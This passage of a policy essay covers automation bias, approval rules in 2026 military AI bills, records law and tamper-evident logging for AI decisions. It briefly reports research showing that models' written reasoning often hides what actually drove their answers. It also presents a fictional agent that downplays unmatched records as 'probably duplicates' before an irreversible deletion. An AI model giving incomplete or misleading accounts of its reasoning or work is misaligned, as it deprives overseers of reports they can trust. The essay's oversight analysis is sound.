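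Newer experiments find the same tendency with AI chatbots. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. The 1,372 participants accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. One of the experiments tested a remedy on 450 people. PsyPost reports that half of them received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on their answers, and that the rejection rate for faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%. Targeting staff have much stronger reasons to be careful than a small bonus, but they seldom get feedback that quickly.

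The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. Agency staff are similarly likely to reject fewer wrong recommendations if they can approve one with a single click but must explain a refusal in writing.

Human review can also miss a bias that runs through many decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Discrimination is hard to detect when reviewers see one applicant at a time, because it shows up as a pattern across many. An official who approves benefit cuts one by one would have the same difficulty.

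Other results are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Five of the nine tested online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks in which they had no stake. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. In the other studies that tested experts on such tasks, the bias was much weaker.

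Kahn and colleagues ran the most relevant test for armed forces. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they were told was an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young people from nine countries, with some university education, who had done the same test in 2022.

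In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust because it counts everyone who kept their first answer, and the number of trials suggests that many of them were already right.

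Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others. Deferring more to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but the cadets had no way to check it. Officers who hear that a targeting system has passed its tests are in the same position if they cannot see the results.

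The cadets' training may explain their advantage, though the study cannot prove it. They were also volunteers looking at pictures for a little course credit, without the fatigue or pressure from a commander that staff can face. The experiment could not test whether people notice something the system fails to flag, which is the kind of failure that mattered at Minab.

Michigan's unemployment agency provides some evidence from real decisions. By 2017, the state had concluded that 44% of the fraud findings in which staff played some part were wrong, about half the error rate of the findings its software made alone. Staff may have handled different cases, so the difference in error rates does not show exactly how much they helped. Even if they did reduce errors, the remaining error rate was higher than any benefits agency should accept.

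### When a second approver helps

US nuclear forces require at least two authorised people to be present when anyone works on a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch centre, two officers check that an order is authentic and then turn keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both.

Human approval of a nuclear launch protects against a rogue or careless individual, but not against a bad order. The US president alone decides whether to launch, and the officers who carry out the order check who sent it, not whether it is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for missile duty, asked how an officer could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

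The EU's AI Act has a two-person rule that requires people to check the substance of a decision. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on street cameras with a watchlist. An agency may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule takes effect with the Act's other high-risk duties in December 2027. EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and those are the uses in which a false match is most likely to lead to detention. The Act also says human overseers should be aware of automation bias, which is a weaker safeguard than requiring a second person to check. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal effects of that provision.

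The two-person rule depends most on the reviewers working separately. Suppose a system proposes 100 wrong targets and the first reviewer misses ten. If a second reviewer checks independently and catches nine of those ten, only one gets through. But if eight of the ten came from an outdated record that both reviewers consult, the second reviewer will miss all eight and catch most of the other two, so about eight will get through. A second reviewer who sees the first one's signature before starting may catch even fewer.

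A second approver helps most when that person uses different sources, decides before seeing the first answer, reports to a different superior, and can block the action alone. Adding a second approver doubles the reviewing time and produces more mistaken refusals. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of lawful targets, two independent reviewers who can each block a strike will wrongly reject nearly 10%. The delay and extra refusals are easier to justify for a planned strike on a building than for the defence of a ship under attack.

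### The approval clauses in the 2026 bills

Four of the military AI bills before Congress in 2026 take different approaches to approval, and none had become law by early December. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require a senior official to determine in writing that a high-consequence use of AI has met standards for testing, legal review, training and record-keeping. The official could not rank below an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The bill expressly covers target recommendation and is the only one of the four to expressly cover cyber operations. But the official would approve a type of use before it is deployed, not each strike.

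Critics also doubt that such an official would be independent. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, the anthropologist Roberto González points out that the signature could come from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and a strong advocate of military AI. A more useful part of the bill sets requirements for the people in charge of a system, including training on how it fails, access to the basis for its recommendations, and the "practical ability" to stop it. These requirements come close to defining meaningful approval, but they apply only "as appropriate to the application".

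Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would make a designated commander accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements". A named person is easier to question than a chain of command. However, the bill defines that person as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system, who could be a general responsible for thousands of strikes but not familiar with any of them. Under the bill, tests "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation, but they don't have to. The bill also exempts systems that are not weapons and systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, so it might not cover Maven.

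Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* relies on a person's ability to understand a weapon, supervise it and stop it. But the power to intervene applies only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer that built a weapon with no way to recall it could argue that the weapon's design made intervention inappropriate. The provisions on people are better because operators would take regular tests in identifying targets by hand and could report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal.

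The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a House bill from Tom Barrett, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, is the only one that would require independent evidence for every target. For five years, a commander or operator would have to verify each target against a second source "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". But people supplied the outdated entry at Minab, so a similar human record could pass this test and still be wrong. The clause would work better if it required recent evidence that the system had not already used. *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (Office of Rep. Tom Barrett, 2026) notes that a related amendment to the defence bill did not reach the House floor.

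| Sponsors | Who is answerable | What that person must do or be able to do | Kind of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand | Senior Pentagon official | Confirm in writing that a use of AI meets set standards | Category |
| Schiff | Highest-ranking officer in command of the system | Exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | Each action or a category |
| Kelly | Commander or operator | Understand the weapon, supervise it and stop it | Mainly supervision |
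| Barrett, Beyer and Jacobs | Each person who authorises, supervises or ends the use of force | Check every target against a second source | Any of the three, plus the check |

None of the four sets a minimum review time or limits how many targets one person may approve in a day. The House bill would require the Pentagon to report how often its procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force, but not how many wrongful strikes they had prevented. Congress would therefore learn more about the procedures' drawbacks than about their benefits.

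### Does delay cost lives?

Wesley and Poynton argue in Small Wars Journal that a rigid requirement for last-moment approval could kill civilians as well as US troops. They describe an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to confirm what the system has already decided. In their view, such approval may reassure the public without adding any judgement. They also question whether people are more accurate than algorithms. Mike Murray, a former head of Army Futures Command, recalled that a soldier who identified 80% of vehicles on flash cards could qualify as a tank gunner, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks.

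In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result. Some defences leave no time for a human decision. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Michael told senators in May about plans for a space-based weapon that would hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch. The House bill exempts missile defence for this reason.

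The argument that human review takes too long is much weaker for planned strikes on fixed sites. A building will usually still be there after a 30-minute review, and the attacker often chooses the hour. Accurate recognition also doesn't settle whether an attack is lawful, since the known fault at Minab was in the site's classification. Even at 98.8% accuracy, a system would get 12 of 1,000 targets wrong. Fast engagements have also killed friendly forces. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries in Iraq fired on allied aircraft in two incidents and killed three crew members. A Pentagon advisory board listed operators' trust in the system among the causes.

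Wesley and Poynton accept part of this. They would require the strongest human review for systems that select people as targets or operate in populated areas, and allow more autonomy for systems used against military equipment in a confined battlespace. This division is reasonable if someone other than a commander under time pressure decides which rules apply.

Software can also reduce the time reviews take. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the September hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. Suppose it sorts 1,000 targets into 900 pieces of military equipment in open country and 100 sites near civilians. Spending ten minutes on each piece of equipment and two hours on each site near civilians would take 350 person-hours, compared with 500 if every target got half an hour. The sorting would have to use recent images, or a site like the Minab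 school could end up in the wrong group.

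## What should be logged, and who keeps the log?

An outsider can tell a careful approval from a rubber stamp only if someone recorded what the approver saw and how long the review took. The log should also cover the rest of the sequence. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an AI agent's run as a path of steps, each with a type of action, an input and an output, and treats human approval as one of those steps. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless alone, but an agent that reads the database and then sends an email may have leaked the data. Because the agent may also take a different path when it repeats a task, an investigator can't recover the original run by entering the request again, so the system has to record each step as it happens.

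### A fictional log entry

In this invented case, Rosa Lind, a data manager at a flood-relief agency, asks an AI agent to remove an old claims database. Tom Brandt, the head of claims, is the authorising official.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who instructed | Rosa Lind, signed in with a smart card, 09:02 on 14 May 2027 | Who set the system to work? |
| Legal authority | Disposal schedule 12, which allows deletion once every claim is in the new system | Was the order lawful, and on what condition? |
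| Exact wording | "Clear out the old flood claims database, it's all been moved over" | What did the official ask for and assume? |
| Configuration | Version 31, set by the integrator at the agency's request; one approval is enough for a deletion | What could the system do, and who set that limit? |
| Model version | Supplier's release of 2 April 2027 | Which software should investigators test? |
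| Data consulted | Claim numbers in both databases; a transfer report dated 3 March | What did the system have to go on, and how old was it? |
| Tools called | Count, compare and delete commands, each with its time and settings | What did the system do, and in what order? |
| Output | Recommends deletion; a report lists 6,600 of 418,900 claims as missing from the new system, "probably duplicates" | What did the system advise? |
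| Warnings shown | "Some records unmatched", in small type, with a link nobody opened | Could the approver have seen the problem? |
| Approver | Tom Brandt | Who is answerable? |
| Time spent | 41 seconds from display to approval | Was there time for a real review? |
| Result | Database deleted at 09:31; last backup expired on 13 June; 6,600 genuine claims lost | What was the harm, and when did it become irreversible? |

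The deletion was unlawful because the disposal schedule required every claim to be in the new system first, and Lind was wrong that everything had moved. The agent found the gap but gave a harmless explanation for it, the screen showed the warning in small type, and Brandt didn't open the link. Without the warning field, Brandt could claim that nothing had looked wrong, and without the configuration, the agency could blame the model for a one-approval rule that the agency had requested. The last field also shows that anyone who checked the entry within 30 days could have restored the claims.

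The exact wording of an instruction can reveal what an official intended as well as what they ordered. In November 2026, Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* published ChatGPT transcripts from the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, who had asked for help rewording an email "without sound like we broke the law". A summary written afterwards would probably have left that phrase out.

For a target-recommendation system, the data field should list every source consulted, with its date. At Minab, such a field would have shown an investigator, and perhaps an approver, that the site's classification was years old. It would not have contained the analyst's 2019 note, but an investigator can use the list to look for sources that were left out.

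A standing instruction needs one full entry for the rule and a shorter one for each case it is applied to. The shorter entries can refer to the rule's wording and configuration, but each must record its own data, output and result, or nobody will be able to find the people wronged under the rule.

### Who holds the pieces

No single organisation automatically ends up with all twelve fields. In a typical arrangement, the records are divided roughly like this:

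| Holder | Likely to have | Likely to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Legal authority, approver's identity, result | The system's intermediate steps |
| Integrator | Configuration, tools called, what the screen displayed | Orders given by phone or in a meeting |
| Cloud host | Times of access, deletions and backups | The purpose of the request |
| AI supplier | Model version and sometimes the text of the request and output | Who approved the action and what happened next |

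In an international report on managing AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) advise that developers build the logging and that organisations using the agents configure it. They say that whoever runs the layer coordinating several agents should keep the trail coherent. In a system like Maven, that would probably be the integrator, a private company with an interest in who gets blamed. A contract should therefore require the integrator to deliver each complete entry to the agency as it is made, with a copy going to someone outside the chain of command.

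Suppliers and hosts may also delete their part of the record quickly. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for businesses that connected their own software to its models provided for deleting requests and answers after 30 days, and approved customers could arrange for it to store none. King County, which includes Seattle, warns its staff that its setting for Microsoft's Copilot Chat is also 30 days, after which unsaved chats soon become impossible to retrieve. It adds that this setting doesn't change how long the law requires staff to keep a record. In most of the cases described earlier, outsiders learned of the software's role more than a month after the action.

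On a classified network cut off from the internet, the supplier may see neither requests nor answers, and so may have nothing to log. The government may have more records than usual, because US policy has required agencies since 2012 to monitor users of classified networks to catch spies and leakers. This monitoring may capture what an officer typed, but security staff collect it for their own purposes, and a record of keystrokes might not show what the system returned.

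### What US records law requires

The Federal Records Act of 1950 requires agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions. Agencies may destroy these records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives. On 21 August 2026, the Archives issued its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*.

Using an AI system does not by itself create a federal record, according to the National Archives. A prompt is likely to become a record if staff save it in an agency system and either circulate it or use it for official purposes beyond their own convenience. An output is also likely to become one if the agency uses it for official business. Text stored only on the servers of a service like ChatGPT or Claude is not necessarily in the agency's possession under the Federal Records Act. Each agency decides which of its AI materials qualify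 as records.

In the fictional case, the recommendation and Brandt's approval would almost certainly be federal records, because the agency relied on them. The step-by-step trail has weaker protection. Under the guidance, it does not count as a record just because the agency keeps it inside the AI system, though it would become one if the agency extracted it for an investigation. For irreversible actions, protection should start earlier, because the trail has to be kept until somebody realises an investigation is needed.

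Even material that qualifies as a record may not be kept for long. Agencies may destroy "transitory" records, which they need for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation, as soon as they stop needing them. They may destroy "intermediary" records, which they use to produce a later document, once that document is finished. An official could argue that a chatbot exchange used to draft a letter ending a grant is intermediary. Deleting the exchange would leave the letter but no record of how the grant was chosen.

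These rules make sense for the Archives' example of an employee who asks a chatbot some early questions for a white paper and never uses the answers, since nobody needs to store those for years. The rules are poorly suited to a strike or a mass cancellation. The Archives could improve them without new legislation by telling agencies to treat the whole trail leading to an irreversible action as a record.

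Guidance issued in August 2025 by the U.S. Army (2025) makes the owners of AI systems responsible for capturing the records those systems generate and for making sure that all user interactions, including prompts, are properly identified. This is better than relying on each user, because the owner can automate the work.

### How the Signal messages disappeared

Some messages in the March 2025 Signal chat about strikes on Yemen were set to delete automatically after one week, and others after four. The public learned of the chat only because someone had added a journalist to it by mistake. American Oversight, a transparency group, sued the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and other cabinet members under the Federal Records Act.

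Every agency involved had a written policy requiring staff to copy such messages to an official system, generally within 20 days. In *American Oversight v. Hegseth* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that these policies were probably adequate, and observed that they applied whether a message concerned a holiday party or an airstrike. But a message set to delete after one week could disappear almost two weeks before the copying deadline.

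Enforcement was weaker still. Under earlier rulings, a court can review an agency's policy but not an individual official's failure to follow it. Judge James Boasberg also found that he could do nothing about messages that were already lost, because American Oversight itself had argued that nobody could recover them.

The judge ordered the officials to notify the Archivist of the United States about messages still at risk. The Archivist would then have to ask the attorney general to act, but the attorney general could decline. The acting Archivist, Marco Rubio, was also secretary of state and a member of the chat. The two sides later agreed to end the case, and the court dismissed it on 1 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Cabinet, Nonprofit End Suit Aiming to Recover Signal Chat* (2026).

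The duty failed because it relied on the people in the chat to save the evidence and then report themselves. Software that writes the log automatically avoids the first problem, but it can't capture an order that a minister sends by Signal to the officer who types the request. The entry should therefore also record any more senior person who gave the order and how it arrived.

A separate law, the Presidential Records Act, covers White House staff. The Justice Department declared it unconstitutional in April 2026. *Judge halts White House's rollback of presidential records-retention policies* (Polantz and Sneed, 2026) reports that the White House counsel then issued replacement guidance that covered only emails and text messages and appeared to leave out disappearing chats. In May, Judge John Bates ordered White House staff to keep following the law. The American Historical Association, one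 of the plaintiffs, notes that staff are barred from sending official records by disappearing message without copying them to an official account. Bates placed no direct restrictions on the president or vice president, who may give the gravest instructions.

### Can the public obtain officials' prompts?

The public may have no right to see a log. By September 2026, no court had published a decision on whether officials' exchanges with chatbots are public records, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). DOGE and the Department of Housing and Urban Development had both refused requests for the prompts they used in writing policy, with the housing department citing an exemption for discussions that precede a decision.

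The Freedom of Information Act covers material that an agency created or obtained and still controls when someone requests it. National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* argues that many chatbot exchanges would pass this test, especially those in a system the agency manages. It contrasts them with employees' web-browsing histories. An appeals court held in 2021 that these were not agency records, because the agencies did not use them and employees could mostly delete them at will. Records that only the supplier holds are the hardest to reach, since the act generally doesn't require an agency to obtain records it never had. An agency that neglects its logs, or leaves them with a contractor, may therefore have less to disclose than one that keeps them properly.

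State public records laws have produced more records, though unevenly. Cascade PBS's *Everett officials, among others in WA, using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) drew on thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs that Washington cities released on request. Most were mundane, but the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition notes that they also revealed alleged bid-rigging.

Pennsylvania's governor refused a similar request from the broadcaster WITF, and in early 2026 the state's open records office largely upheld the refusal, treating unshared chats as personal working papers. Chats that staff had shared or reviewed in a pilot programme lost that blanket protection. WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026) notes that staff may use generative AI only for drafts that a person then reviews, which lets the government argue that almost every chat is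 just a draft. The human review requirement, though meant as a safeguard, could therefore help keep these chats from the public.

### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has a clearer duty to log. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Suppliers and the public bodies that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties start in December 2027, along with the Act's others for high-risk systems.

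Six months is short compared with the time investigations can take. Eight months after the terminations in the humanities case, the judge ordered DOGE to hand over its records, and the Robodebt commission examined decisions from seven years earlier. The Act requires suppliers to keep technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator in the third year might find a full description of the system but no logs of what it did.

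The EU AI Act doesn't specify what a log must contain for most systems, but it does for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

### The logging clauses in the 2026 bills

Three of the US bills on military AI would require records, but none of them contains such a list.

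| Sponsor | Systems covered | What the Pentagon must record | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand | High-consequence uses, including target recommendation and cyber operations | Enough "to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review" | "As appropriate to the application" |
| Schiff | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI in decisions on force | Target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, including the accountable commander | Must be detailed enough to check compliance afterwards |
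| Kelly | Autonomous weapons and Pentagon AI | Relevant target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions | "To the maximum extent practicable" |

Gillibrand's clause covers the most important systems but leaves the log's contents entirely to the Pentagon. Schiff's is the firmest, although it may not cover Maven. Schiff and Kelly both use the phrase "decision logic", which could mean the program's code, a confidence score or an explanation written by the model. None of the clauses expressly requires the log to record the exact wording of the instruction, the model version, the warnings on the screen or how long an approver took. They also don't set a retention period or specify who should hold the log.

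Kelly's bill would also create a central record of incidents, including cases in which a system chose a target its commander did not intend, even if nobody fired. This is useful because such near misses can reveal a fault before it kills anyone.

Broad wording is reasonable because a drone and a benefits program need different records, and a detailed statute could become outdated within a few years. "Enough to support investigation" is the right aim. But the Pentagon would be the first to decide whether its logs met that aim, and it might discover that a field was missing only after a disaster. Congress could put a short list of required fields in the statute, let the Pentagon add to it, and require regular trials in which an outsider picks a past action at random and tries to reconstruct it from the log.

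### Cost, privacy and spies

Storing text is cheap. If 100,000 users each make 50 requests a day and each entry takes up 20 kilobytes, the log grows by 100 gigabytes a day, or 36.5 terabytes a year. At an ordinary commercial price of about two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping one year's entries for ten years would cost roughly $90,000. Classified storage costs more. Copying every satellite image into the log would cost far more, but an entry can instead identify the exact version of an image, as long as someone keeps the original.

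The larger expense is skilled staff. A 2021 White House memo required civilian agencies to keep much simpler computer-security logs. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the requirements. The agencies cited a lack of staff and technical difficulties. A logging law that didn't fund staff would probably have a similar result.

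Privacy is a harder objection. Managers could use a log that times every approval to discipline slow workers, which would encourage the haste the log is supposed to expose. A benefits log could duplicate the personal files of hundreds of thousands of claimants. Agencies can reduce these risks by barring the use of review times in routine performance ratings, and by recording a reference to a claimant's file instead of copying it. They can also delete entries for ordinary requests after several months and keep full entries for years only when an irreversible action followed.

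A detailed log would also interest foreign spies, since it would show which targets a government was considering and what it knew about them. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs can come under attack and need their own protection. In 2024, US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and copied some of the information the companies had collected for court-ordered surveillance. This risk is a good reason to encrypt the log, divide it between separate systems and restrict who can read it, but not a strong reason to go without one, because the targeting system already contains most of the same secrets.

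### A model's explanation as evidence

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Bengio and colleagues recommend logging it, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. An investigator should keep this text but not assume that it gives the real cause of a decision. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but an agency should run the same kind of test on a newer model before relying on its explanations.

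Experiments provide better evidence. In the fictional case, investigators could give the same model the same request and data 100 times, then repeat this without the transfer report of 3 March. If the model recommended deletion 90 times with the report and 10 times without it, the report was probably a major cause. Investigators would need the exact wording of the request, the configuration, the data and a working copy of the model version. Suppliers regularly retire model versions, so a copy may be hard to get later.

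The National Archives does not treat an unmodified commercial model as a federal record, so an agency that uses one has no duty under the records act to keep it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the models it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. That is one supplier's voluntary promise, and preserving a model doesn't guarantee that an investigator may run it. A government contract could require the supplier to preserve the model and let investigators run it for as long as the agency must keep the log.

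## How can the public trust a secret log?

The agency that gives an instruction usually also keeps the log of it, and if the log is classified, the public may never be allowed to read it. People then have only the agency's word that the records are complete and unaltered. Cryptographers have found ways for outsiders to check part of this without seeing the secrets.

### A chain of fingerprints

A hash function is a program that turns text of any length into a short, fixed-length string that serves as the text's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. Changing one comma in the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two texts with the same fingerprint.

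In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's own text and the fingerprint of the entry before it. The fictional flood-relief agency's deletion could produce this chain, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters:

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lind asks for the old database to go | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Screen warns that some records are unmatched | 7c1e | b204 |
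| 3 | Brandt approves after 41 seconds | b204 | 19fa |
| 4 | System deletes the database | 19fa | e583 |

Suppose the agency removes entry 2 to hide the warning. Entry 3 still carries entry 2's fingerprint, b204, but it now follows entry 1, whose fingerprint is 7c1e, so anyone who checks the chain finds the break. If the agency changes entry 3 to carry 7c1e, entry 3's own fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one in entry 4. If the agency also updates entry 4, the chain is consistent again, but it no longer ends in e583.

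Only someone who wrote down e583 beforehand can detect the repair. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, therefore lets operators copy the latest fingerprint to a separate store. Without an outside copy, an agency could also delete the newest entries without leaving a break.

An agency can delete old personal data from the log without breaking the chain. The *aiAuthZ* design erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their fingerprints, and adds an entry recording the erasure. A benefits agency could delete claimants' details this way.

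### One entry in a million

Checking a chain means reading every entry, which is slow for a large log and impossible for someone who is allowed to see only one entry. A Merkle tree solves both problems. The computer takes the fingerprint of each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs, takes the fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until only one is left. This top fingerprint depends on every entry in the log.

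To prove that an entry is present, the log's keeper supplies the neighbouring fingerprint at each level of the tree. The checker combines the entry's fingerprint with the first neighbour, combines the result with the next, and so on. The final result should match the published top fingerprint. A log of eight entries has three levels, so the proof needs three fingerprints. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log of a million entries needs only 20, or 640 bytes.

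An inquiry into one air strike could therefore receive a single entry and confirm that it was in the log on the day of the strike, without reading about any other strike. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. These proofs stay small even for very large logs. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes this kind of log for AI agents, cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a 3-kilobyte proof.

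### Outside witnesses

The agency needs to publish only the top fingerprint, which nobody can turn back into the entries. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked fingerprints to the researchers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta. Their company, Surety, began printing a fingerprint weekly in the New York Times in 1995. Anyone who wanted to alter Surety's records would have had to alter every library's copy of the newspaper. Estonia's government says it has used a related system since 2012 to detect changes to official registers, including health records.

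The largest system of this type, Certificate Transparency, protects websites. A browser confirms that it has reached a bank's real site by checking a certificate that a company issued to the bank, but issuers make mistakes and hackers sometimes break into them. The issuer therefore sends each new certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to add it, usually within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari require at least two such promises. The bank can then watch the logs for certificates it never requested. About 2.56 billion certificates have been logged since 2013, according to the Certificate Transparency website.

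A dishonest keeper might show one version of a log to a court and another to a legislative committee. Independent witnesses make this much harder. Each witness signs a new top fingerprint only after receiving proof that the new log extends the version it last signed, and outsiders accept a fingerprint only if enough witnesses have signed it. Witnessing is still new, and although transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports 15 witness devices held by custodians around the world, one team at Google is behind all of them. A government log would need witnesses that the government does not control, such as a court, a university and a newspaper. A log that must last for decades also needs signatures that stay secure for that long. Large quantum computers could break many of today's signatures, and the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*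 (December 2026) disclosed mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer US post-quantum standards.

Witnesses do not read the entries. On the web this matters little, because anyone can inspect the certificates. Browser makers can also stop trusting an issuer that misbehaves, and much of the logs' effectiveness comes from that threat. Hicks (2023) warns in *SoK*, a survey of such logs, that revealing a fault does not by itself make anyone correct it. A classified log lacks both the public readers and the penalty.

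### Sealing a record and opening it later

A plain fingerprint does not always protect a secret. If an order contains only the name of one of 5,000 known sites, an enemy can calculate the fingerprint of each name and see which one matches. A commitment prevents this by mixing a long random string into the record before taking the fingerprint. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares a commitment to a locked box. Nobody can read the message inside, and the person who locked the box cannot swap the message for another.

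To open a commitment, the agency releases the record and the random string, and anyone can recalculate the fingerprint. If the Pentagon had published commitments to its target files before the war with Iran, it could later have proved which version of the Minab file its staff had used, and it could not have substituted a tidier one. A commitment does not force an agency to release a record, but it lets everyone see that the record exists and has not been released.

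Even the timing of a commitment can reveal information. An enemy who sees a burst of new commitments at midnight may guess that an attack is coming. An agency could avoid this by publishing one fingerprint for the whole log at the same hour every day, whether or not anything has happened.

### Proving that a sealed record obeys a rule

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A common example uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind checker who suspects that they are identical. The checker hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who can see the colours will always answer correctly, but someone guessing will be right only half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in 20 rounds is less than one in a million, so 20 correct answers convince the checker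 that the balls differ without revealing which one is red.

Modern versions replace the rounds with a short file that anyone can check. Without revealing anything about the target, an agency could prove that a sealed approval record carries two different people's signatures, that each person took at least ten minutes, and that the newest satellite image was less than 30 days old. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) suggests using similar proofs to check that a company has paid its taxes when the auditor isn't allowed to see its accounts.

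Zero-knowledge proofs only work for rules exact enough for a computer to apply. A program can compare dates and count signatures but cannot judge proportionality, so these proofs are much better suited to approval procedures than to the hardest questions in the law of war. They also don't establish that the inputs are true, so a proof will still be valid if the date on an image is false.

### When the rule is secret too

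The 2024 US memorandum on AI in national security and its 2026 replacement both have classified annexes. The public cannot read the rules in these annexes or check whether agencies follow them. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposes a record-keeping system for secret rules. An agency seals its records and publishes proofs that they obey a rule, while the records and the rule both stay secret. Anyone can check the proofs, and the agency cannot backdate a record or delete one without accounting for it. One variant charges an agency a fee for breaking a rule without revealing what it did. The system could run on Ethereum, a public blockchain.

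These proofs could show that an agency applied its secret rule consistently, but not that the rule was good. If the rule allowed every strike, every strike would pass. Someone with a security clearance and no stake in the result would still have to read the rule. The proofs could then show everyone else that the agency had applied the rule that person read.

### Secret court orders

Frankle, Park and colleagues built and tested an accountability system for the court orders that let US investigators obtain people's data from technology companies (*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, 2018). Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts. Judges often seal these orders, and some then forget to unseal them. The companies are often barred from telling their users. In 2016, the authorities also arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging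 judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

In the design, everyone involved posts to a public ledger, a list that anyone can read and nobody can edit.

| Who posts | What they post | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to the order and the date its seal expires | An order exists, and the court later opens the right one |
| Law enforcement agency | A commitment to its request for data, with a proof | The request matches a judge's order |
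| Company | A commitment to its response, with a proof | The company handed over only what the order covers |
| Courts jointly | National totals | How much surveillance judges approve |

The courts calculate the totals without showing one another their figures. Each judge splits a figure into 12 shares that add up to it and sends one share to each of 12 regional appeals courts. If there were only three appeals courts, a judge who had issued seven orders might send them 120, −93 and −20. Each appeals court adds up the shares it has received, and these sums add up to the national total. All the appeals courts would have to collude to learn one judge's figure.

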